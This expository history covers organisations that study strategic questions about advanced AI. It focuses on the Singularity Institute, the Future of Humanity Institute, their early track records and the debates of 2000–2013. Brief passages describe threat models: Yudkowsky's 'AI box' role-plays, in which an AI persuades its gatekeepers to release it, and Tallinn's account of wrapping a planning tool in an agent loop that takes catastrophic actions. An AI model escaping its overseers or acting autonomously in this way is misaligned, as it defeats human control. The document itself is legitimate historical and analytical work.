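# Organisations working on strategic questions about advanced AI: their history and their track records

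## Strategic questions about advanced AI, and what counts as a track record

Since about 2000, a small but growing number of organisations have studied when advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might arrive, how it could shift wealth and military power, whether people could lose control of it, and how states and companies should prepare. They include university institutes, independent nonprofits, foreign-policy think tanks, a few grant-makers, teams inside the companies that build AI and, more recently, government bodies. The subject borders on computer science, but much of the work is forecasting, policy analysis and advice to decision-makers. Donors and governments have paid for more than two decades of this work. Judging what they got for the money requires some agreement on terms and on what would count as evidence.

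### Terms

Advanced AI is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, or more. Writers use many competing terms for it; *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, from the Institute for Law & AI, reviewed 69 terms and 101 definitions. Some definitions describe the form of the machine, others the technical route to it, its effect on society, or the dangerous things it could do. Dafoe (2018), in the Oxford research agenda *AI Governance*, defined it relative to the technology of the time, as systems "substantially more capable (and dangerous) than existing (2018) systems". Taken literally, that definition is out of date, because leading systems already pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence initiated by governments and guided by more than 100 experts. Definitions tied to a date tend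 to become outdated faster than comparisons with human work. In the 1990s, for example, the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers", set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second, and had to revise it six times within a decade.

Dafoe uses "transformative AI" to mean advanced AI that could radically change welfare, wealth or power, and "superintelligence" to mean AI that is vastly better than humans at all important tasks. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) usually means a machine with abilities about as broad as a human's, though it has no agreed definition.

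An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, and his definition, reproduced in the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, covered both. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so extinction alone would be a poor definition. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, therefore counts extinction as a catastrophe only if it comes early. Dafoe lists four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI. Only one, superhuman systems whose goals do not match human values, requires a machine that disobeys. The other three are surveillance and manipulation strong enough to entrench a dictatorship, a war between great powers, and a slow erosion of values as competition forces everyone to trade them for power.

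Alignment is the technical problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Much current research works with a weaker notion based on behaviour, because scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals or values today's systems have, if any, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Claims of success therefore depend on what is meant by alignment. In one of the senses that *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) distinguishes, an aligned system is one that reliably does the tasks people give it. Almost every more competent product counts as progress in that sense, but a group that worries about systems behaving well in tests and badly afterwards would not accept that.

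AI governance is the study and design of the rules, institutions and agreements under which people develop and use AI. The term can also mean the governing processes themselves, good or bad. In *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, Dafoe (2019) distinguished this descriptive sense from a normative one, in which the processes must be effective, legitimate, inclusive and adaptive. He divided the work so that safety researchers study how to build the system, while governance researchers study the institutions around its builders, including whether the builders have the time and incentives to be careful.

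A strategic question is about when advanced AI will come, how it will change the balance of power and risk, and what to do about it, rather than how to engineer a safe system. 80,000 Hours' *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* gives the example of whether a few actors or many should control AI. Funders also use the phrase. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, recommended $100,000 over two years for AI Impacts, a small research group that planned to spend it on "strategic questions" about the potential risks of advanced AI.

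### Three examples

Predictions of when advanced AI will arrive differ widely. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* put AGI on course for 2027, while the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expected progress towards it to take decades. *What Are the Real Questions in AI?* contrasts the two views to explain why policy debates go badly. People who expect human labour to be obsolete in a few years and people who expect AI to add half a percent to economic growth will find each other's proposals baffling. Dafoe cites a survey of AI researchers whose median respondent gave about a 10% chance that AI would outdo all humans at all tasks within a decade, and about a 25% chance within two. He cautions against relying heavily on those numbers, because the respondents had no known record of accurate probabilities and were not experts in forecasting.

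One strategic question is who will develop advanced AI first, and whether it matters. Dafoe asks how much depends on the size of the leader's lead, the country it is based in, and how it is run. The size of the lead affects safety because precautions plausibly take time, and a developer with a close rival has less of it. It is also hard to tell who is ahead. The Institute for Law & AI cites work by Murdick and others in which the definition of "AI research" affected the measures used to compare countries, and therefore their ranking.

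Dafoe asks how a government should prepare for an imagined case in which a leading laboratory concludes that, with a big push, it could reach superhuman ability within 6 to 24 months in fields that might include cyber-operations and persuasion. A government that starts thinking only at that point is late, but one that starts much earlier faces what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma": early rules may turn out useless or harmful and be hard to remove, while waiting for conclusive data leaves society exposed.

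These questions overlap, and few existing disciplines have methods for them. *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy*, an essay its author no longer endorses, calls them "enormous, entangled, under-defined". People also disagree about which of them to work on now. *Which questions can't we punt?* argues that AI will multiply the world's capacity for strategic research, perhaps a hundredfold in about five years (the stated range is 1.5 to 15), so researchers today should concentrate on decisions that fall before then. That includes near-term checks on power but mostly excludes the law of outer space. The argument assumes fairly continuous progress, with small transformations before large ones, and is weaker if superintelligence arrives in a sudden jump. Readers can therefore disagree about whether ten years of work on a remote question was far-sighted or premature.

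### Which organisations count

An organisation does sustained strategic analysis if it has standing staff, several years of work, and a public body of research on strategic questions. Outsiders can check all three conditions, which is the main reason for choosing them, but the conditions do not measure the quality of the research.

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute passes the test. It had research staff for most of two decades and produced books, papers and technical reports, including Dafoe's agenda. But the test works better for periods of an organisation's history than for the organisation as a whole. One of the institute's researchers recalls in its final report that AI was not yet a core part of its academic research in the early years (Sandberg, 2024, in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*).

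A technical laboratory does not qualify as an organisation working on strategic questions, however good its science. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that trains and studies open language models, has the staff and publishes research, but mostly about how models work. PauseAI, a campaign group that wants a halt to the development of the most powerful systems, writes about strategy, but its main business is winning support for an answer it already holds. Aschenbrenner's essay is entirely strategic analysis and has been widely read, but it does not qualify because it is a single work by one man. The *International AI Safety Report* is a harder case because it has a chair, a writing team of more than 30 and now a second edition. It is best treated as a recurring publication to which organisations contribute.

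The bodies that can pass can usefully be distinguished by who funds them and whom they have to satisfy. A university institute benefits from the university's reputation but has to follow its rules. Sandberg remembers taking on less relevant research to pay the bills, and hiring under pressure to produce work that outside faculty members on the appointment panels could follow. An independent nonprofit doesn't face those panels but depends on donors. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, sets out the agenda of one such nonprofit, Forethought. Forethought has also hired someone to make sure that its papers lead to action, according to *A personal take on why you should work at Forethought maybe*. Think tanks write for people in and around government and usually treat AI as one subject among several. At the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, for instance,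 Scott Singer co-directs a China AI Initiative and convenes unofficial diplomatic dialogues, according to the page where Singer and Munga (2026) present the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

A funder that also does its own research, as Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025) has done, can end up judging work on questions its own staff helped to frame. A company team, such as the governance researchers at Google DeepMind, can see systems before the public does, but its employer has commercial reasons to keep important information private. A government institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, has direct access to ministers but is also accountable to one. Money and people often move between these kinds of organisation. For example, Open Philanthropy's grant to AI Impacts went through another nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

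### Five kinds of evidence

An organisation's track record is what it has forecast, found, built or changed, as far as others can check it. There are five kinds of evidence, all of which can mislead: forecasts whose dates have passed, peers' judgments of the quality of its research, the adoption of its ideas, the people and organisations it has produced, and the decisions it has changed.

Forecasts can eventually be checked against what happens. But most of those that have come due are short-range, while the most important questions about advanced AI are long-range. A single probability also reveals little about a forecaster's accuracy, because giving an event a 10% chance isn't proved wrong whether or not the event happens. Judging accuracy requires scoring many forecasts together.

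Peers can spot bad arguments that a list of publications would not reveal, though in a small field they may share funders and assumptions with the people they review. Counting papers is a worse way to assess a track record. The Future of Humanity Institute reported 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters and 5 books between November 2005 and July 2007, but Sandberg acknowledges that a fair amount of this work may have done more to meet the terms of grants than to advance the institute's purpose.

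Ideas can spread because they are striking, and their meaning can change as they spread. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, in an Oxford programme connected with the institute, developed the analysis behind the claim that 47% of jobs may be at risk from automation. Sandberg calls that claim "widely cited (and misunderstood)". Judged by citations alone, the work would look like a triumph, despite the misunderstanding he describes.

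People and organisations are the usual evidence for field-building, which means creating the researchers, agendas, venues and funding that a new subject needs. The risk is claiming credit for people who would have entered the field anyway or who only passed through. In his agenda, Dafoe thanks Dario Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic, among others, for helpful comments and conversations. This shows contact, but not who influenced whom or what Amodei would have done without it.

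Changed decisions are the kind of result closest to what a donor hopes to achieve, though a decision can also change for the worse. They are also the hardest results to assign credit for. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 12 companies published or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025. Researchers, campaigners, regulators and the companies' own staff could all claim some of the credit.

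All five are also weaker because much of the record comes from the organisations themselves. Sandberg acknowledges that his account "will not be unbiased, nor complete", but few annual reports include such a warning.

Someone judging an organisation would ideally know its counterfactual impact, which is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose an institute publishes an important idea in 2014 that someone else would otherwise have published in 2016. The institute's contribution is then to make the idea available two years sooner, plus whatever people did with it because they had it early. That may be worth a great deal or very little, and nobody can rerun those two years without the institute to find out.

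### The catastrophe that does not happen

Track records are hardest to judge on the outcome that matters most, whether AI causes a catastrophe. If no catastrophe occurs, the reason may be that the danger was always small, that humanity was lucky, or that somebody's work prevented it. These explanations are hard to tell apart because there is only one world and no comparison group. If a catastrophe does occur, there may be no survivors to assess the forecasts.

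Humanity's survival would be weak evidence that an organisation had reduced the risk of extinction, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the risk is 10%, and an organisation either reduces it to 9% or has no effect. With a population of 8 billion, that reduction would save 80 million lives in expectation. The probability of survival is 91% if the organisation succeeded and 90% if it did not. An observer who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely, and then saw humanity survive, should raise the probability of success from 50% to only 0.91 / (0.91 + 0.90), or about 50.3%.

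So any assessment has to rely on intermediate evidence, meaning events on the path from a piece of research to a lower risk. In the Institute for Law & AI's terms, a "key actor", such as a company or a government, makes a "key decision" that is hard to reverse. Others try to influence that decision with "assets", which include technical findings, worked-out proposals and personal networks. Research quality, ideas and trained people are evidence about the assets, while a changed decision is evidence of a later step. Whether that decision reduces risk remains a matter of argument, which is one reason funders have disputed whether outsiders can evaluate such organisations at all.

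It may be possible to choose better intermediate evidence. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a method it calls "conditional trees", interviewing 24 people to generate forecasting questions about the risks of advanced AI. The method is meant to find nearer events whose outcome would change a person's estimate of the distant risk. If someone commits in advance to doubling that estimate should a certain event occur by 2030, the event is worth watching, and others can check whether an organisation foresaw it or helped to prevent it.

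## 2000–2010: the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described what he called an intelligence explosion. A machine that was better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, and so on. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. The writer Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in 1993 under the name "technological singularity".

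Much of the discussion after that took place on mailing lists. Both founders in this part of the history, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, belonged to the Extropians, an online community of transhumanists, who hope to improve human bodies and minds radically through technology (Ough 2025, *The Anti-Catastrophe League*). Other organisations were concerned with powerful and dangerous technologies before the Singularity Institute was founded. Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. When Yudkowsky (2000) announced a paper on AI design in May 2000, he signed himself a member of the Extropy Institute and a senior associate of the Foresight Institute, which was mainly interested in nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the molecular scale. The Singularity Institute has a good claim, however, to be the first organisation devoted to advanced AI. *Timeline of AI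 safety*, a wiki chronology that tries to record every launch in the field, lists none earlier.

### A plan to build superintelligence

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence began as a project to build advanced AI, not to study its risks. On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky, who was 20 and self-taught, published *The Plan to Singularity*. It proposed writing a "seed AI", a program less intelligent than a person but able to redesign itself repeatedly, using the intelligence it gained each time, until it was far beyond any human. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was the technology most likely to wipe out humanity and that AI would prevent this, so he considered speed essential: "To avoid losing, we need to outrace nanotechnology." Yudkowsky's (2000) email announcing the plan proposed open-source development that would spark an AI industry, and gave 2010 as the target date.

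Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000, according to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, another wiki. Until 2006, the institute's tax returns gave its main purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". It first asked the public for money in 2001, in a notice preserved in the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. The notice gave its long-term purpose as to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching the first AI to surpass humans. Later accounts are milder. Many years afterwards, Open Philanthropy explained a grant to the organisation and described its founding mission as to "help humanity prepare". The wording of 2000 and 2001 is the better standard for judging the institute against its original goal.

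The institute used "Friendly" as a technical term, and from early on it treated safety as a feature of the AI it meant to build. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) asked which design features would make an artificial mind benevolent. He argued that an AI's psychology would probably differ from a human's, in ways that depended partly on its designers' decisions. There was therefore no reason to expect human kindness or fear human resentment from a machine unless something in its design produced them.

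The institute also launched Flare, a programming language for AI work, in July 2001 and cancelled the project in 2003.

### Why Yudkowsky stopped

Yudkowsky published an unusually harsh account of his own early reasoning in a series of essays from 2008. *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* sets out the argument that had persuaded him in 1997 to try to build a superintelligence as fast as possible. If life has no meaning, he reasoned, every outcome is worth zero. That possibility therefore adds nothing to the expected value of any choice and doesn't affect which one is best, so one may as well act as if life has a meaning. Humans have argued for millennia without finding that meaning, so they need a superintelligence to work it out. If the machine then wiped out humanity, either that was the right thing to do or nothing was right or wrong, and neither case gave a reason not to build it.

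Yudkowsky later pointed out that the cancelling step works equally well if every outcome is worth 100, so it does not depend on meaninglessness. The younger Yudkowsky's more serious mistake was to assume that any reasoning able to compel an arbitrary mind to act must be what people mean by "right". Without that assumption, there is no reason to expect a very intelligent machine to discover human morality and then obey it.

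In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky recalls that in 2001 he kept admitting a higher probability that he was wrong while finding new justifications for the same plan. *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) dates his change of mind to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 proposals and realised what they would have done if anyone had carried them out. Until then he had accepted that humanity might die from nanotechnology, but not that the singularity itself could go wrong. He now concluded that he wasn't ready to write code and had to say so, which lowered his status among AI researchers, who gave credit for working programs or at least for a request to fund one.

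This also changed his view of racing. He had once made the common objection to safety work that careful projects would lose to careless ones. He now thought that being the best of the available projects would not help if even the best one killed everybody, because he was "not being graded on a curve".

The objection came up again in the comments below the essay. A reader whom another commenter addressed as Shane Legg, the name of a researcher who soon afterwards co-founded the AI company DeepMind, called the new strategy risky. He wrote that anyone who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things, and that the solution would probably take longer than building the first powerful AI. The other commenter replied that there was no point in arriving sooner at a bad outcome. Both points are reasonable. The first is about what a small institute could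 realistically achieve, and the second is about whether winning the race would be worth anything.

The only evidence for the late 2002 date is Yudkowsky's own recollection six years later, and he warns that memory is "reconstructed each time we recall". He may well have changed his mind then, but the institute's records show that the organisation took most of the decade to follow. In May 2007 it still planned to build AI, and revised its mission to "developing safe, stable, and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence". That September it made Ben Goertzel, an AI developer, its director of research. In July 2008 it backed the launch of his OpenCog project, an attempt to build general AI in the open, and 11 interns worked on the project that summer. The mission statement did not mention "the probability of humanity surviving future technological advances" until 2010.

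### Writing, summits and money

The Singularity Institute had decided not to build anything yet, and its main output was writing. In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed "coherent extrapolated volition", the idea that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly, rather than on what they ask for. The proposal is meant to avoid making today's moral errors permanent, but it leaves open how anyone would compute these improved wishes and whether different people's would agree.

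His next major statement was a chapter for an academic book on catastrophic risks. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) wrote that the greatest danger of AI is that people "conclude too early that they understand it". He gave the example of the first communist revolutionaries, who wrongly expected communism to bring workers shorter hours and better lives. Somebody who programmed an AI to bring about communism or libertarianism could make the same kind of mistake, even if the AI carried out the programme faithfully. The makers of a safe system therefore have to choose the right goal as well as build a machine that pursues it.

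The Singularity Institute also tried to reach people who would not read a technical paper. In its spring 2004 newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), it asked for volunteers to build a website called "3 Laws Unsafe" before the film *I, Robot* was released that July. The website was meant to argue that Isaac Asimov's fictional rules for robots would not work. In the same newsletter, the institute was looking for major donors to match $10,000 in support of Yudkowsky's research, which shows how small the organisation was.

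In his "AI box" experiments, which began in 2002, Yudkowsky played an AI locked in a computer, and a volunteer played the gatekeeper who had to keep it there. The gatekeepers in the first three games, two in 2002 and one in 2005, let him out. In his essay *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (2008), he reported that he had also played further games for money and lost two of them. A handful of role-plays is little evidence about real machines, but his wins count against the claim that no person would ever open the box.

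In February 2005 the institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, where it found richer supporters. The investor Peter Thiel led a fundraising drive that winter that matched donations up to $100,000, and then joined its board of advisors. On 13 May 2006 the institute held the first Singularity Summit, a one-day meeting at Stanford University. The summits continued every year until 2012, in the Bay Area or New York. They brought together scientists, investors and futurists, although attendees were not necessarily worried about the singularity. The institute's bookkeeping did not keep up with its growth. In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, discovered that a former contractor had stolen $118,803.

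Blogging probably did more for the institute than any of this. From 2006 Yudkowsky wrote long series of posts on probability, bias and AI, later known as the Sequences, first on the blog Overcoming Bias. In February 2009 he started his own site, LessWrong. Many participants in the fellowship programme that the institute began that year had first heard of it there. The third edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the standard university textbook on AI, came out in December 2009 and was the first edition to mention Yudkowsky and Friendly AI.

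The institute was less successful at stating its case in one place. Goertzel, by then a critic, complained in *Ben Goertzel: The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea* that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the topic and still had not found a clear logical argument that advanced AI was likely to destroy humanity. He wrote that readers had to construct one themselves. Goertzel had an interest in the answer because he was trying to build such an AI, but he had also been the institute's director of research and was a careful reader.

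### Three researchers in Oxford

By 2003 Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in Oxford's philosophy faculty and had already published on existential risk. The philosopher Julian Savulescu told him that James Martin, who had made a fortune in information technology, planned to fund research on the future at Oxford. Bostrom made his case to the university's development office. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford the money to set up a school containing many research institutes. The gift was more than £70 million according to Ough, or $100 million according to the Lifeboat Foundation (2007). Bostrom's share paid for a few people for three years.

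*Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, a third wiki, dates the founding to June 2005. The institute's first count of its own work begins in November, and Anders Sandberg, one of its first researchers, did not start work there until January 2006. The institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom during these years, Sandberg recalls in its final report.

Most of the Future of Humanity Institute's early work was on human enhancement, meaning the use of drugs, devices or genetic changes to make healthy people cleverer, stronger or longer-lived. One reason was that the European Union funded the institute's first major project, ENHANCE, from 2006 to 2008, with the Oxford team working on cognitive enhancement. Another was that the institute shared offices with the Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics, its partner in the project. Enhancement also had journals and colleagues who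 could recognise good work, while the study of humanity's gravest risks was not yet an established discipline. Bostrom and Sandberg were transhumanists who cared about the subject anyway, so it would be unfair to treat all of this work as a detour.

The institute counted 88 papers, articles, chapters and books for the period from November 2005 to July 2007. That would come to about one a month for each of four people, so the count may well include work by associates. The institute also listed 32 papers in preparation and 20 reprints and translations. The work covered a wide range of subjects. One of the institute's philosophers co-edited a volume of essays on Wittgenstein, which was published a month after the count ended.

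Sandberg's report quotes an explanation for this from inside the institute, that without enough private money "we have to chase academic funding pots". The explanation adds that it would be unfortunate if private donors then decided not to give because the resulting work was less relevant. Any new institute faces this problem, but a donor in 2007 would have had only the institute's word for what it would do with unrestricted money.

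The Future of Humanity Institute's work on enhancement succeeded by ordinary academic standards. In 2011 the institute's most-cited article was a 2009 paper by Bostrom and Sandberg on cognitive enhancement. But the institute had begun winding down this work in about 2010, because its researchers had come to think that enhancement would probably have a small effect on the world compared with catastrophic risks and AI.

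### Catastrophic risks and copied brains

The move towards those risks was already visible in 2008. From 17 to 20 July the Future of Humanity Institute held an international conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford. AI was one of several topics, and Yudkowsky was one of the speakers. The organisers also asked participants to estimate the chance of various disasters before 2100, in a survey that the institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* describes as informal. On 21 July the former diplomat Sir Crispin Tickell chaired a workshop for academics and policymakers. According to the institute's *Record of the workshop on policy foresight and global catastrophic risks* (2008), the purpose was to discuss what governments, particularly Britain's, could do immediately to make society more resilient.

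In September Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom edited with the astronomer Milan Ćirković. It covered asteroid impacts, nuclear war, totalitarianism and nanotechnology alongside Yudkowsky's work on AI, which until then had appeared almost entirely outside academic publishing. Sandberg calls the conference a milestone in building an academic community, though he is judging his own institute's work. The book at least gave later researchers a respectable source to cite.

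The same year, Sandberg and Bostrom published *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical roadmap that grew out of a workshop in May 2007. Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer, and the roadmap laid out the advances in technology this would need. The idea attracts people thinking about advanced AI because engineers might copy a mind without first understanding how intelligence works. Sandberg says that the field has stayed small, but that many of the visions of 2007 had become practical reality by the time of a follow-up workshop in 2023.

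The Future of Humanity Institute survived beyond its first three years partly because about ten private donors gave it money between 2008 and 2010. By then it had close ties with Yudkowsky's circle. It had supported the blog Overcoming Bias since its launch in November 2006, and Bostrom, Sandberg and Yudkowsky were among the blog's early contributors.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson held the decade's main strategic argument on that blog in November and December 2008. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had started the blog and was a research associate of the Oxford institute. The two disagreed about what would happen when AI approached human ability. The Singularity Institute later turned the exchange into an ebook of more than 700 pages, which also includes later essays by both men and a second debate between them.

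Yudkowsky expected a single AI project to pull far ahead of all others over weeks or hours rather than years or decades. His main reason was feedback. People invented writing, science and computers, but these inventions did not redesign the human brain. An AI that improved its own design would become better at making further improvements. He thought this loop would probably either stall or accelerate rapidly, and that a pace comfortable for humans would be a strange coincidence. He compared it to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Physicists stacked many layers of uranium and graphite without starting a self-sustaining reaction. Once each fission caused, on average, slightly more than one further fission (about 1.0006), the reaction rate doubled every two minutes.

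He also argued from human evolution that small changes in design can produce enormous differences in what a mind can do. A human brain is only three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, but only humans have been to the Moon. An AI would have further advantages, since it could run on faster hardware and copy itself onto more computers.

Hanson argued from economic history. By his rough figures, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunters, every 1,000 years among farmers and every 15 years in the industrial era, so each change of era multiplied the growth rate by between 60 and 250. Another change of that size would give an economy that doubled within weeks or months. Although Hanson was on the "gradual" side of this debate, he expected an extremely fast transition. He thought the growth would be spread across much of the world economy,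 because the first farmers and the first industrialists had not taken over the planet. Other people copied them, traded with them or hired their experts, so each new method spread before its inventors could get very far ahead.

Hanson expected the same of AI because he thought intelligence consisted of many useful pieces of knowledge and technique, with no single secret behind them. He therefore thought a project that bought most of its pieces from others would beat one that tried to make everything itself. On feedback, he cited Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer who in the 1960s set out to build tools that would make his own team better at building tools. The tools were brilliant, but the team did not take over the world. Hanson also thought that brain emulations, which many firms could make and sell, might well arrive before hand-designed AI.

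Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's loop had never closed, because every improvement still had to pass through unchanged human brains. He objected to the growth figures for the same reason. They all came from a world where the brain's design was fixed, so they could not show what would happen once it changed. He added that two AIs with very different designs might find it hard to swap parts, even if the leader wanted to sell.

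The disagreement was partly rooted in method. Hanson trusted concepts that economists had already tested against data, and thought that new ones, such as Yudkowsky's "optimization power", were too untested to support so dramatic a forecast. One of his closing essays is titled "What Core Argument?". Yudkowsky thought that past trends were a poor guide when their causes were about to change. His position better explains why AI might be unlike earlier technologies, while Hanson's better explains why one small team would be unlikely to keep the benefit to itself. The reactor comparison does not address Hanson's point, because a chain reaction has no competitors.

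What each organisation ought to work on depended partly on whether one AI project would suddenly overtake the rest of the world. If it would, that machine's values would matter more than almost anything else, and the Singularity Institute was right to concentrate on them. If many AIs and their owners would instead develop together, law, property and trade would still constrain them, and economists and political scientists had as much to contribute as AI designers. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the question again in person in 2011, at the trading firm Jane Street, and neither persuaded the other.

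## 2010–2013: the first outside assessments

In 2010 a donor who worried about advanced AI could give to the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute, but had little information about either beyond what its own staff wrote. Over the next three years other people began to assess them. Kaj Sotala, a writer on LessWrong, counted what each organisation had produced. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, questioned the Singularity Institute for two years and then explained at length why he would not recommend it.

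### Counting outputs

In *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, Sotala (2011) compared the Singularity Institute (SIAI) with the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) to decide where to donate. SIAI, unlike FHI, had not published a report on its achievements for those years, so he took its figures mostly from its blog and website. He counted only concrete outputs, ignored fundraising and hiring, and used citation counts from Google Scholar.

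| 2008–2010 | Future of Humanity Institute | Singularity Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and chapters | 22 highlighted journal articles, 34 book chapters | 15 papers |
| Citations | 59 for the 22 articles | 1 |
| Books and long works | Three editions of two books | The Sequences, about a million words |
| Talks and media | 95 talks, about 100 media appearances | Not counted, but far fewer |
| Events | Three academic or policy events | A Singularity Summit every year, and others |
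| Money | About $711,000 (October 2008 to September 2009) | $426,000 (2008), $628,000 (2009) |

Sotala found the Oxford institute's achievements "a lot more impressive overall", though he noted that it was less focused on AI. Money does not explain much of the difference, since the Oxford institute's budget was only about 13% larger than the Singularity Institute's revenue in 2009. That budget is a commenter's rough estimate, made by doubling the Oxford institute's donations because it had said that donors supplied about half of its income.

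The citation counts are less informative than they look. One article on cognitive enhancement received 39 of the 59 citations, but a first draft had been on Bostrom's website since 2006, so it had years to collect them. The other 21 articles had 20 citations in total. Papers from 2010 had almost no time to be cited.

Citation counts also excluded the Singularity Institute's main product, the Sequences. Sotala thought they might have more impact than all the articles from both organisations combined, but had no way to measure it. LessWrong had received more than a million unique visitors by the end of 2010, but that figure did not measure what they did afterwards. Sotala also listed the Singularity Institute's 27 visiting fellows as an achievement, and a commenter objected that the number would have been the same if they had all done nothing.

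A donor also needs to know what the next donation would buy, which past output does not directly show. Carl Shulman, another LessWrong commenter, estimated that a two-year research post at Oxford would cost about $200,000. He guessed that one in two or three people hired would be as good as Anders Sandberg or the philosopher Toby Ord. On those figures, two years of work from one such researcher would cost $400,000 to $600,000. Sotala had no similar estimate for the Singularity Institute, which had also stopped doing several of the things he had counted. Yudkowsky had finished the Sequences, and Ben Goertzel had left.

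### Karnofsky's first questions

GiveWell had concentrated on fields such as international aid, but its readers kept asking about the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky first answered them in a short GiveWell blog post, *Singularity Summit* (2010). He wrote that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject, but he did not think that donating to the institute was a strong opportunity to do good.

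In the comments, readers asked how any ordinary charity could compete with even a small reduction in the risk of extinction. Karnofsky replied that this came close to "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your wallet and promises an astronomically large reward. If you multiply the reward by even a tiny probability that the stranger will deliver it, you seem obliged to pay. Karnofsky said he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the number, but he objected to acting on a probability he had no sense of just because he could not confidently call it small enough to ignore.

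Nick Beckstead answered with an analogy to voting. In some American swing states, a single vote has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet nobody calls voting a Pascal's mugging. If a donor had the same chance of reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the expected reduction would be one in a billion, or about seven lives with the world's population at the time. Beckstead thought a lifetime of good donations could plausibly achieve this, but admitted he couldn't show it. Karnofsky's doubt was about that missing step, whether a donation to this particular institute would reduce the risk at all.

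In February 2011, Karnofsky continued his investigation by interviewing members of the institute's staff and asking them to list everything it was doing (Karnofsky 2011). One project was a "Persistent Problems Group", a panel of experts who would sort out the academic literature on popular but poorly understood topics such as diet.

### The conversation with Jaan Tallinn

In May 2011 Karnofsky phoned Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who had helped create Skype and who supported the institute. Dario Amodei, who co-founded Anthropic a decade later, joined the call. The discussion continued by email until late June, and Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published the whole exchange. Tallinn estimated a double-digit percentage chance that humanity would die in an AI disaster. He compared the situation to a terminal illness, in which doing nothing was much worse than starting too early.

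Karnofsky thought that starting too early could be useless. He compared the institute's research to designing Facebook before anybody had invented the computer. He thought that by the time the work was needed, people would have better tools and could quickly redo it. Amodei's doubt went further, because he found the terms "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI so vague that they might not apply to whatever was eventually built. He also suggested that a company such as Google or Facebook might change everyone's idea of intelligent systems within a few years.

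Most of the emails were about a design that Karnofsky called the "Google Maps" AGI. The user states a goal. The program predicts the outcome of each possible action, scores the outcomes against the goal and displays the best plan. It then stops, as Google Maps suggests a route without driving the car. Karnofsky thought such a program would be dangerous in the hands of a greedy or malicious user. He did not see why it would seize resources or rewrite itself, because it contained no instruction to act.

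Tallinn replied that somebody could turn this machine into an agent by adding a trivial "master" program, which would repeatedly query it for the best next action and carry that action out. His example was a loop that kept querying the machine for which data to send over the internet to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. He also expected competition to encourage this, since a machine is idle while it waits for its user. Karnofsky granted that the extension was "probably though not definitely" trivial, but did not think sensible people would make it.

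Tallinn ended by summarising what Karnofsky would have to believe to consider the institute's work nearly worthless. The first AGI would have to be a tool like Google Maps, have no harmful side effects, and never be used to build another kind of AGI. Tallinn put the chance of all three below 10% based only on the number of conditions, and probably below 1% after considering the evidence. Karnofsky did not fully accept the summary. He thought it more likely that specialised AI would make the institute's work obsolete first, or that everyone was using the wrong framework. Each was asking the other to prove a detailed prediction, and they never agreed on who had the burden of proof.

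### The argument for Friendly AI

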